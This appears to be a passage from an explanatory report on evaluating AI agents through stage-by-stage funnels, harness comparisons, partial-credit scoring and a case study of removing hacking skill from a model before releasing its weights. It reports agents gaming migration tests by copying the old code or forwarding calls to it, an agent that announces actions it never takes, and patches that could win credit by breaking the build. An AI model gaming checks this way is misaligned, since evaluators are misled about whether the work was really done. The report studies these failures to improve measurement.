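| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 180 | 179 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepAgents | 180 | 179 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.7 | OpenCode | 180 | 171 | 88 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Codex | 180 | 71 | 19 |
| MiniMax M3 | Codex | 180 | 127 | 55 |
| MiniMax M3 | DeepAgents | 180 | 86 | 56 |

DeepSeek resolved more than three times as many issues as Kimi with Codex as the harness, but with OpenCode, Kimi resolved more than DeepSeek's 58. Kimi's low score with Codex is poor evidence about its programming ability because 109 of its 180 runs never reached a valid completion.

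A run can resolve the issue and then end abnormally, so valid completion is not a prerequisite for success. This happened in 25 of the 2,880 runs on this benchmark, ten of them from MiniMax with DeepAgents. That combination resolved 56 issues and MiniMax with Codex resolved 55, but the order reverses if only valid completions count, with 46 for DeepAgents and 55 for Codex. The other ten fixes are useful only to a team that recovers patches from runs that end abnormally.

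Zhang and colleagues divide the remaining runs into those that end abnormally and those that finish without submitting a valid result. Preventing abnormal endings requires better handling of time limits and errors, while preventing invalid results requires attention to how the agent decides it has finished and where it saves its work. Across three models and all six benchmarks, DeepAgents lost nearly ten times as many runs to abnormal endings as to invalid results, while Codex lost about the same number to each.

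Runs that finish without a valid result are easy to overlook because nothing crashes. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents produce files such as documents, three models made 360 runs with the Codex harness. About 321 ended normally, but only 206 left a new file where the task required it, so a crash log would have missed the other 115. GPT-5.5 delivered a valid file in all 120 of its runs with the same harness, which shows that the tasks could be completed with Codex.

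An agent can complete its runs validly and still do poor work. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days, Kimi completed all 400 runs validly with Codex but averaged 12 points out of 100. With OpenCode, it completed 88% of its runs validly and averaged 70.

In some runs, Kimi stated what it was about to do, then neither did it nor wrote anything to the user, but these lapses can account for very little of the 58-point gap. They happened in 7% of runs with Codex and 41% with Pi, another low-scoring harness, but in none with OpenCode. The affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones in the same harness.

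### Comparing a harness change with a rerun

Changing the harness usually matters much less than these examples suggest. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses, partly on the same 45 hard tasks, and repeated runs with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of those 45 tasks, and rerunning with the same harness typically changed just as many.

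Some combinations of model and harness showed larger effects. On a set of 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses. The lower scores were associated with replies that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not let the model continue.

The two studies' findings are fairly consistent. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the 45 tasks, DeepSeek reached a valid completion in at least 94% of runs with every harness, and its success rate stayed between 31% and 36%. Kimi's valid completion rate ranged from 26% to 96% across harnesses, and its success rate from 11% to 49%. A harness seems to affect success most when it prevents a model from finishing.

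The harness can also matter when the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, imposed such a limit and compared two configurations of one harness. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks when it received the full conversation. It solved 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened when the work stalled.

An evaluator could use the same approach to find out what caused the aligned Gemma's failures. The funnel shows where its runs failed with each harness, and the controls show that the problem was not confined to security, but neither identifies the cause. They could rerun the ordinary coding tasks while changing one thing at a time, such as the thinking mode, the command format or the compressed copy, and compare each result with an unchanged rerun. If one change let the aligned version solve ordinary tasks about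 as often as the ablated one, a remaining gap on the security tasks would be much better evidence of a disadvantage to defenders.

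## Structural and mechanical design: following one run or testing each stage alone

An evaluator can get a result for each stage by following every run from the first request to the final output and recording where it fails, as in the repair funnels. Alternatively, the evaluator can prepare input for each stage and test that stage alone. Two studies from July 2026 apply these methods to engineering outside software. One follows agents that analyse buildings and beams, and the other tests models on four separate stages of designing a tiny generator.

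### From a written request to a structural analysis

To check whether a frame can carry its loads, an engineer writes a model file that lists the joints, the members between them, the materials, the supports and the loads. A program called a solver then calculates how far the structure moves and the force in each member. The solver cannot check whether the file describes the structure the client wanted, so if the file gives a beam the wrong length, the solver still returns precise figures based on that length.

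In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave this work to agents running nine language models. The main set has 50 written requests for structures such as steel frames, trusses and continuous beams. Each model attempted every request three times in each of two settings, for 1,350 runs per setting. In the automatic setting, the agent could choose from specialised skills (packages of guidance for particular kinds of structure). In the generic setting, it had only a general structural skill and the skill for the requested analysis.

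The percentages in this table are conditional pass rates.

| Gate | Requirement | Automatic | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Enough joints and members | 1,265 (94%) | 1,175 (87%) |
| Runs | The solver returns movements or forces | 1,246 (98%) | 856 (73%) |
| Right structure | Every joint, member, support and load matches the reference | 1,136 (91%) | 337 (39%) |
| Right response | The solver's results are within 1% of the reference | 1,128 (99%) | 329 (98%) |
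| All requirements | For example, the right solver or a report | 1,119 (99%) | 297 (90%) |

Qin and colleagues published a separate total for each check, so some runs with the right structure could in principle have failed to execute. At most eight runs in either setting could have done so, because a run needs both the right structure and solver results to pass the response check.

In the generic setting, 519 runs passed the "runs" stage but failed at "right structure", about half of the setting's 1,053 failures. About six in ten of the generic runs that produced solver results had modelled the wrong structure, so an executable result was weak evidence of a correct one. In the automatic setting, about one in eleven had the wrong structure. An evaluator who stopped at execution would have reported success rates of 92% for the automatic setting and 63% for the generic one, but the end-to-end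 rates were 83% and 22%.

The structure check may be too strict, however. It allows joints to be 5 cm out of place and loads to be 5% off, but it rejects any extra joint or member. Engineers can legitimately divide the same beam into two pieces or four. An agent that divided it differently from the reference would fail this check. It would also fail the next one, the response check, even if its forces were right, because that check first requires a matching structure. The specialised skills describe what the agent's model file should contain, so they may help partly by giving the agent the benchmark's conventions. The counts do not show how many of the 519 runs had a sound model in an unexpected form.

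The two settings also differ in several ways, including the guidance on how to validate a model, so the experiment cannot show which part of the guidance helped. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 97.3% of automatic runs and 36.7% of generic ones, and the gap was almost the same with a different agent harness, OpenClaw (96.7% and 36.7%). In the generic setting, 71% of the combinations of model and request failed all three times, so bad luck was not the main problem.

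A second set of tasks used images or technical drawings instead of written descriptions. Across six combinations of AI models, agents identified the type of structure in 675 of 846 runs but built the correct structural model in only 453. Recognising that a drawing shows a truss is much easier than working out all of its members and supports.

A third set contained requests with missing or contradictory information. The right response was sometimes to ask a question and calculate nothing, so a gate that required solver results would have penalised it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed all 303 checks on asking for clarification and not proceeding with bad input, but it met every requirement in only 84.7% of its runs on this set.

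### What the first failed stage means

In the automatic setting, 231 of the 1,350 written-request runs failed. Qin and colleagues labelled each with the first stage it had failed:

- 127 modelled the wrong structure.
- 85 did not produce an adequate model file.
- 9 failed a check of the agent's written response, which a language model judged.
- 8 had the right structure but the wrong solver results.
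- 2 chose the wrong kind of workflow.

The researchers warn that such a label is "not a causal diagnosis of model reasoning". An agent that described the wrong structure would get the same label whether it had misread the request, confused two units or followed poor guidance.

The order of the checks also affects the labels. In the generic setting, 838 runs have "wrong structure" as their first failure. That equals the 519 runs that executed with the wrong structure plus the 319 that had a model file but never produced solver results. The labelling rule evidently checks structure before execution, while the table above puts execution first. A developer who saw 319 runs failing at execution in the table might try to fix the connection to the solver, while one using the labels would look at the model files. Nearly all of the 319 runs had both faults, and neither count shows whether the bad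 model file stopped the solver from running.

The high pass rates at the last two gates are weak evidence of the agents' skill. Once the model file is right, the solver does the calculation, and it is ordinary software that gives the same answer each time. Survivor selection would also bias a comparison of the two settings at those gates, since only 337 generic runs reached them.

### Four separate tests for a tiny generator

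A vibration energy harvester turns the shaking of a machine or a bridge into electricity for a small sensor. Su, Luo and Hu (2026), in *VEHBench*, use a common type in which a thin beam is fixed at one end and may carry a weight at the other. A layer on the beam produces a voltage when it bends. The beam generates the most power when its natural frequency is close to that of the vibration. The benchmark approximates that frequency as

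$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{3EI}{mL^3}}$$

where $L$ is the beam's length, $EI$ its stiffness and $m$ its effective mass. A designer can lower the frequency by lengthening the beam, but this also changes the power, the stress and how far the tip moves. Fixing one requirement can easily break another.

The benchmark has 763 tasks based on designs from published research. A program applies formulas like this one to check each proposed design, so no human or language model has to judge it.

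| Stage | Tasks | What the model receives | What it has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 240 | A design brief | Propose a design, ask for missing information or declare the brief impossible | A composite from 0 to 1 |
| Search | 208 | A starting design and feedback from the checker | Improve the design within six checks | Final power divided by a reference design's power, or zero if the design breaks a requirement |
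| Recovery | 156 | A misleading history of earlier attempts | Reach a design that meets every requirement | Share of tasks |
| Selection | 159 | Five acceptable designs and a stated priority | Rank them | Agreement with the correct order, from −1 to 1 |

The triage composite mainly rewards a model for using each of the three responses when it is needed and not otherwise. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a model that always proposed a design would be right 56% of the time on one part of the set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 57.5% of all triage tasks, but it never asked for information when some was missing, and its composite was only 0.207.

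Twelve models completed all four stages. These six show how much the order changed, with each model's rank among the twelve in brackets.

| Model | Triage | Search | Recovery | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.574 (1) | 0.196 (5) | 30.1% (7) | 0.835 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.549 (2) | 0.390 (1) | 37.2% (5) | 0.824 (9) |
| Hunyuan Hy3 | 0.425 (6) | 0.161 (6) | 47.4% (1) | 0.839 (6) |
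| GPT-5.4 | 0.428 (5) | 0.133 (9) | 42.3% (4) | 0.887 (1) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.317 (9) | 0.107 (12) | 45.5% (2) | 0.843 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 (12) | 0.239 (3) | 16.0% (11) | 0.840 (5) |

A different model ranks first at each stage, but only Gemini's lead in search is clear. At the other three stages, the gap between the top two models could be due to chance. The rank correlations between stages run from −0.26 to 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only twelve models, even 0.38 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.8. The data are good evidence that a model can be strong at one stage and weak at another, as MiMo is, but they cannot establish that the stages are unrelated.

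The ranks also don't show how poor most of the search results were. A baseline that kept the design from the literature scored 0.307, and Gemini was the only model to beat it.

### What prepared input leaves out

Testing each stage separately avoids survivor selection because every model gets the same input at each stage. A model that is bad at finding designs still gets five acceptable ones to rank. This makes the comparison of ranking skill fair, but in real work the model, or someone else, would first have to find those designs.

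Su and colleagues compared the two skills in a further test with 46 groups of matched tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus picked out the one acceptable design from five in 24 groups and produced an acceptable design itself in 4.

Multiplying results from separate tests does not give the success rate of a whole run, either. Suppose that a system completes the first of two stages correctly with probability $p$. It then succeeds overall with probability $q$ if its first stage was right and $r$ if it was wrong. Its end-to-end success rate is

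$$S = pq + (1-p)r$$

If $p$ is 80% and $q$ is 90%, their product is 72%. A system that notices its early mistakes and still succeeds half the time after making one would reach 82%. A system that never recovers, and whose own correct output is harder to work with than the evaluator's clean version, might have a $q$ of 70% and succeed only 56% of the time. Separate tests on clean input measure $p$ fairly well, but they can give the wrong value for $q$ and do not measure $r$.

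VEHBench's recovery stage is meant to measure something like $r$. The model receives a history in which earlier steps moved the design in a harmful direction, and it has to recover an acceptable design. For both the search and recovery stages, the study reports how often each model finished with a design that met every requirement. Gemini did so in 96% of search tasks but 37% of recovery tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 62.5% and 16%. MiMo and GPT-5.4 did better in recovery than in search, with MiMo going from 33% to 46% and GPT-5.4 from 36% to 42%.

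A bad history thus seems to have done great harm to some models' results and none to others'. The comparison is rough because the recovery tasks cover only some of the search tasks and the stopping rules differ. A search ends at the first acceptable design, while a recovery run continues until it has used all its checks.

Most models reacted to the planted error. On average, they moved away from the bad design in 81% of tasks but reached an acceptable one in only 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved away in 97% of tasks and reached an acceptable one in 16%. It would have ranked first on a recovery test that gave credit for noticing the problem.

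Su and colleagues then replaced the misleading history with a short summary of the current design, the best acceptable design so far and the checker's latest results. On 36 tasks, the average recovery rate of four models rose from 50% to 63%, with a 95% range for the gain of 5 to 21.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 11 recoveries to 23, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 23. The old conversation had evidently made recovery harder for some models, although the summary may also have helped by organising the useful facts. A developer could easily try this change before replacing the model.

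Recovery rates from the planted errors could overstate how well models recover from their own. When a model makes a mistake, it may have misunderstood the problem, and it will probably still misunderstand it at the next step. A model given a planted error doesn't start with that misunderstanding. Nobody has checked whether the rates are too high on these tasks.

The same gap affects the study's advice to use different models for different stages. In a simulation, Su and colleagues chose a model for each stage on one part of the data and scored the choices on the rest. Using MiMo instead of Gemini for recovery raised the success rate at that stage from 32.6% to 42.4%. Nobody ran the four stages in sequence, so the simulation does not show whether MiMo can recover from Gemini's own mistakes.

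### Estimating the damage from early errors

Some researchers try to account for carried-forward errors when they mark a finished solution. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) divides solutions to mechanical engineering problems into eight stages, and a language model marks each stage out of ten. A formula then reduces each stage's mark according to the marks of the stages it depends on. If a flawless calculation depends on a single earlier stage that scored 5, its mark falls from 10 to 5. This adjustment lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 4.12 to 2.87 out of 10.

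The formula assumes the damage from an early mistake rather than measuring it, so a solution that corrected the mistake would lose as many marks as one that did not. In the study's data, the unadjusted mark for describing the problem barely correlated with the mark for the final answer (0.06). Adjacent stages were more closely correlated (0.69 between the algebra and the final answer), so errors may affect the next stage more often than they affect the whole solution.

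*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions with intermediate values that a program calculates when it generates each problem. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46–59% of the correct intermediate values. For some models, up to a quarter of the wrong answers contained all of them and went wrong only at the end. Each additional intermediate value in a problem raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but problems with more steps may also be harder in other ways.

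### Both methods on the same task

A direct measurement would have the same system do each stage separately and the whole job, on the same tasks. The software experiments that gave repair systems the correct lines to edit did part of this by comparing a run from a correct intermediate result with a run from the beginning. They did not test whether a system could recover from a wrong location.

Several benchmarks test both single stages and longer jobs, but use different tasks for each. *MLOps-Bench* has six categories for single stages and a seventh for work that spans stages, such as making a deployed model read information saved during training. If agents did worse in the seventh category, the cause could be the handover between stages or harder tasks.

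*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests four stages of software maintenance separately and chained together. The best agent succeeded on 52% of build tasks, 21% of monitoring tasks, 24% of repairs and 14% of test-writing tasks. The product of these rates is about 0.4%, so one would expect no successes on the chained tasks, whether there are 14 or 18 of them (the paper gives both numbers). A result of zero would therefore not show whether the handovers had caused additional failures.

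The design that comes closest is for computer chips. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three tasks for a single chip component. In the first, an agent turns a written specification into code that describes the circuit. In the second, it receives working but physically weak circuit code and must produce a manufacturable layout. The third goes from the specification to the layout. All three have the same specification and goals, and the second and third use the same final checks.

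An evaluator can compare the first two tasks, done separately, with the third under the same total budget. If an agent did well on both halves but badly on the whole, the difficulty would be in connecting them. The harness also records when an agent goes back to change the circuit code after a problem appears in the layout, and whether the design improves afterwards. This would measure how well the agent recovers from its own decisions, which VEHBench does not measure.

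Zhou and colleagues had not yet run this comparison when they published the design. Their one component had not passed its final layout checks, and a single component would be a narrow basis for general conclusions anyway. They report only pilot results, including two tasks on another component. In the first, three agents each repaired the component's faulty code in both of their attempts. In the second, the same agents each had one attempt to write tests that would expose 17 planted faults. One agent caught all 17, one caught a single fault, and the third agent's tests wrongly flagged the correct circuit as faulty.

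## Code migrations scored in stages, and the case for one final score

In a code migration, programmers move a whole project to different technology, for example from C to Rust, and keep its behaviour the same. In a repair benchmark, at least one test fails until somebody fixes the program, but in a migration the old program already passes every test of that behaviour, so an agent that changes nothing gets full marks. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this problem "blindness" in *SWE Refactor Bench* and add two more gates to deal with it.

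### Three checks on a migrated program

The benchmark has 20 tasks from real open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. Seven tasks change the programming language, seven the framework that the application relies on, three the platform it runs on, and three the tools that build it. The agent works alone for up to 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, without internet access. Its finished code then faces three gates:

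1. **Migration audit:** GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new code and answers a list of questions about whether the new technology has really replaced the old. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. One failed question fails the run.
2. **Behavioural tests:** Hong and colleagues ran the original programs and recorded what they did, which produced 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. A migrated program must pass every check for its task.
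3. **Agent review:** six coding agents have an hour each to find a difference between the old program and the new one. To reject a migration, a reviewer must supply a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

Eight models, four of them at several levels of reasoning effort, made 520 runs.

| Gate | Runs left | Conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 520 | |
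| Migration audit | 340 | 65% |
| Behavioural tests | 88 | 26% |
| Agent review | 28 | 32% |

End-to-end success was 5.4%, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no successful run. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort level, completed 5 tasks.

Hong and colleagues ran the behavioural tests on every submission, even those that had failed the audit, to count how many bad submissions the tests alone would have accepted. Of the 118 runs that passed every test, 30 had failed the audit. In typical cases, the agent copies the old C code into a file with a new suffix, or writes a thin layer of Rust that forwards every call to the old code. Kali similarly passed tests by deleting functionality.

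Some of the 30 are less clear-cut, including five from the migration of cmark, a text-formatting program, from C to Rust. The agents translated the program into Rust statement by statement, keeping C's manual memory management and losing the safety that was the purpose of the move. Each of the five passed seven of the eight audit questions, and a user who only wanted Rust code might have accepted them.

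Two outside researchers also judged 156 of the runs without seeing the audit's verdicts, and they agreed with it on 140. The audit was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, and two of those 14 runs had passed every behavioural test. A few of the 30 may therefore be real migrations.

The opposite failure was much more common. In 252 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke at least one recorded behaviour, so an evaluator who used only the audit would have accepted far more bad work than one who used only the tests.

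The counts also show a difference between build-tool and framework migrations, which would look equally hard from a final score alone. Agents succeeded on 7.7% of runs of each kind, but they failed at different gates.

| Migration | Runs | Passed audit | Also passed tests | Also survived review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 (54%) | 6 (18%) |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 (19%) | 14 (56%) |

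For build tools, the recorded tests missed most of the faults that reviewers later found, so a team doing this work should write more tests. For frameworks, the tests already caught most of the bad submissions. The 56% is not good evidence that agents write sturdier framework code, because only 25 highly selected submissions reached the reviewers. There are also only three build-tool tasks, so one unusual project could change the build-tool rates a lot.

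Whether a migration passes the last gate depends heavily on which models review it. The two reviewers that used Claude Opus 5 each found a fault in more than half of the 88 submissions, while the other four each found one in 22–26%. Without the two strongest reviewers, 46 migrations would have passed instead of 28. If Hong and colleagues switched to stronger reviewer models, the same migrations would score lower.

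### Checks that end without an answer

*SWE Refactor Bench* awards points for each reviewer that produces no valid test against the migration, so a reviewer whose tools crashed would add as many points as one that searched carefully and found nothing.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, use a check with three outcomes to avoid this kind of error. In their repair system, one agent writes an attack on a vulnerable program, a second agent patches the program, and the first then looks for another way in. Each time the system runs an attack, it records one of these results:

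- **Reproduced:** the attack ran and worked.
- **Blocked:** the attack ran and did not work.
- **Inconclusive:** a time-out, a failed build or a missing file prevented a proper test.

If inconclusive results counted as passes, an agent could get credit for fixing a flaw by breaking the build, since no attack works on a program that doesn't run. The harness for GenProg's PHP patches had a similar problem. Counting inconclusive results as failures would instead make a fault in the test machine look like a security flaw in the patch.

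While the agents are working, a patch moves on only when the required attacks are blocked, so an inconclusive result doesn't let it through. For the final score, Iranmanesh and colleagues use attacks that the agents have never seen and leave inconclusive results out of the calculation:

$$\text{share blocked} = \frac{\text{blocked}}{\text{blocked} + \text{reproduced}}$$

Suppose a patch faces ten attacks. It blocks six, two succeed, and two are inconclusive. The score excludes the inconclusive attacks, so it is 6 out of 8, or 75%. It would be 80% if they counted as passes and 60% if they counted as failures.

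Leaving out inconclusive results can cause survivor selection. A patch that made eight of the ten attacks impossible to run and blocked the other two would score 100%. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of inconclusive results next to the score, as Iranmanesh and colleagues propose, and rerun those checks where they can. The team also scores a vulnerability as zero if the system doesn't deliver an accepted patch for it, so a system can't raise its average by giving up on hard cases.

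In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a new way past a patch that had blocked its first attack. Patches from the full process blocked 84.7% of unseen attacks on average, compared with 78.1% when the same model patched each flaw in one pass. The full process cost $2.09 per flaw, up from $0.45 for the single pass.

### The case for one final score

Many evaluators still prefer to publish one end-to-end score, which lets them compare very different systems without agreeing on the stages. In *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*, Plantenberg and Damonte call the share of tasks resolved "the foundation of coding agent evaluation", even though they built a tool at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, to examine the results behind that figure.

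Their own results show that models with close scores can differ in ways that matter to a buyer. Using the same harness, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 267 of 523 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 254. On one set of tasks where the two models tied, Opus averaged 184 steps and cost $2.79 per run, while Gemini averaged 271 steps and cost $1.24. Both models failed on 216 tasks. A language-model judge found that each had at least partly identified the cause in more than 85% of these, so a developer should probably improve how the models finish a fix before improving how they search. The judge relied heavily on one reference solution per task, so its labels are only a guide.

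Final scores are also comparable only if everyone uses the same final check. The migration agents' success rate is 23% if the evaluator stops at the behavioural tests, 17% after adding the audit, 9% after adding four reviewers and 5% after adding all six.

The argument from users' needs is stronger. Somebody who replaces a library wants the new one to work, and Hong and colleagues argue that a library that gives a wrong answer once in a thousand calls is not a replacement. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the behavioural checks, but only 26% passed them all. Eighteen runs failed exactly one check, and that check could be important. For example, four models that migrated the same web application all failed the same single check because they had changed the format of its web addresses, which would break every existing bookmark and shared link.

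End-to-end success should therefore be the main metric for anyone who plans to use the output without further work. But many users have a programmer who can finish the job. A migration with one known fault could save that programmer weeks, yet on a pass-or-fail metric it gets the same score as an untouched copy of the old code.

In their guidance, AI companies mostly stress a different advantage, that a final score doesn't penalise an agent for taking an unusual route. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not expect. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*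 also recommends checking outcomes instead of a fixed sequence of tools when a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

This is a good argument against gates such as "opened the right file" or "wrote a correct plan", which agents can sometimes skip and still succeed. It doesn't apply to gates that check the finished code, as all three in *SWE Refactor Bench* do, because an agent may produce that code however it likes. The cmark migrations are a borderline case, since the audit rejected them for how the new code was written. That seems fair if the client wanted safer memory management, but the task description has to make this clear.

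Finally, a single score gives developers fewer intermediate targets to game. If a company earns credit for patches that compile, it can train its model to make trivial changes that always compile. Those changes would earn no credit if only finished work counted.

A single score, however, gives developers a strong incentive to game the last gate instead. The 30 unmigrated runs would have counted as complete successes in a benchmark that used only behavioural tests. Adding a gate makes cheating harder as long as an attempt must pass every gate to score any points, because copied code that passes all the tests still gets zero if it fails the audit. Gaming is mainly a danger when each gate is scored separately.

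### Partial credit and misleading averages

There are good reasons to award such points anyway. In the same guidance, Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Its example is a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than one that fails immediately.

TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark of office tasks in a simulated software company, gave half of the credit for progress and half for finishing:

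$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times F$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earned four of five points scored 0.4, while one that earned all five scored 1.

Later benchmarks handle partial credit in several ways. *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026) uses a weighted average of five qualities, with a pass mark of 0.60. Correctness has a weight of only 0.35, so by the weights alone, a well-organised program that does nothing correctly could score 0.65 and pass. The marking scale guards against this by deducting 1.5 or more for solutions that don't function. According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench, a test of attacks on real browser flaws, measures progress in steps, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses.

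An invented example shows what goes wrong when an evaluator averages the gates. Two systems each attempt 100 tasks.

| | Usable answer | Compiles | Passes all tests | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 90 | 60 | 20 | 57 |
| System D | 50 | 45 | 25 | 40 |

System C's average is 17 points higher, but D finishes five more tasks. The average mostly rewards C for answers that later fail. TheAgentCompany's formula, with one point per gate, would also favour C, by 38 to 33. D would come out ahead only if finishing the task carried more than three quarters of the weight, instead of the formula's half.

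Scores also diverge from success rates in *SWE Refactor Bench*, although its scoring rule is stricter than most. A run scores zero unless it passes the audit and every behavioural test. If it passes, it receives 0.4, plus 0.1 for each of the six reviewers that finds no fault. GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort had no accepted migrations but scored 10.5 out of 100, because three of its runs reached the reviewers. Qwen 3.8 Max had two accepted migrations and scored 10.0. Build-tool migrations scored 31.4 and framework migrations 12.0, although their success rates were identical.

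Averaging the behavioural checks is no better. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 89.1% of them on average and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 84.1%, but Sol had four accepted migrations and Luna had none. With only 20 runs each, luck could explain the gap in accepted migrations, but a buyer relying on the average would still have chosen Luna without knowing that none of its migrations had been accepted.

An average score is useful when each part of the work has value by itself, as when an agent fixes ten unrelated bugs. It is a poor summary of a migration scored in stages, because success at an early stage is often worthless unless the later stages also succeed.

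### One number for a safety intervention

Developers sometimes also report the effect of a safety intervention as a single score. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and promised to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, by 4 November. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, or filter how people use them, so Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability before releasing them. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal.

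The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choice. It succeeds if any of three attempts works. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

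These scores show that the released model is still very good at writing attacks, and far better than its predecessor. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By that standard the removal looks helpful, because it took Kimi from above DeepSeek's open model to below it.

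The size of the effect is much less certain. All four percentages match whole numbers out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). If the benchmark has 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, and the lowest p-value McNemar's test could give is 0.5, which would be very weak evidence that the removal had any effect. The benchmark could also have 42 or 63 tasks, in which case the evidence would be stronger.

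On the other hand, allowing three attempts can hide a larger loss of skill. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the published scores would correspond to a drop in single-attempt success from about 54% to 42%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough illustration, but an attacker who gets one chance may have lost more ability than the published scores show.

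The scores also don't show where the failed attacks stopped. A model that still finds the flaw and crashes the program but can't take control of it would remain useful to a skilled attacker, who could do the last step by hand. A ladder like ExploitBench's would show whether this happened. NIST, the US standards agency, reported how far the older Kimi K3 got through a simulated attack on a company network. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, and the best American models reached 28.5. But an average of 17 could mean that every run stopped near the middle or that some finished and others barely started.

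The largest unknown is how much the removal harms defenders, because Moonshot's comparison covers only attacks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general coding agents, which suggests that it remains a strong programmer. But there is no comparable score for the version without the removal, and general coding isn't security repair. Material about attacks may also teach a model to recognize why code is vulnerable, which it must do to write a good patch.

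Moonshot could find out by having both versions repair the same flaws and scoring each stage. Removing training data does not directly teach a model to refuse, so coverage might hardly change, and the patches might compile just as often. Any loss would then appear at the later stages, in patches that fail to stop the attack or that stop it but not a similar one.
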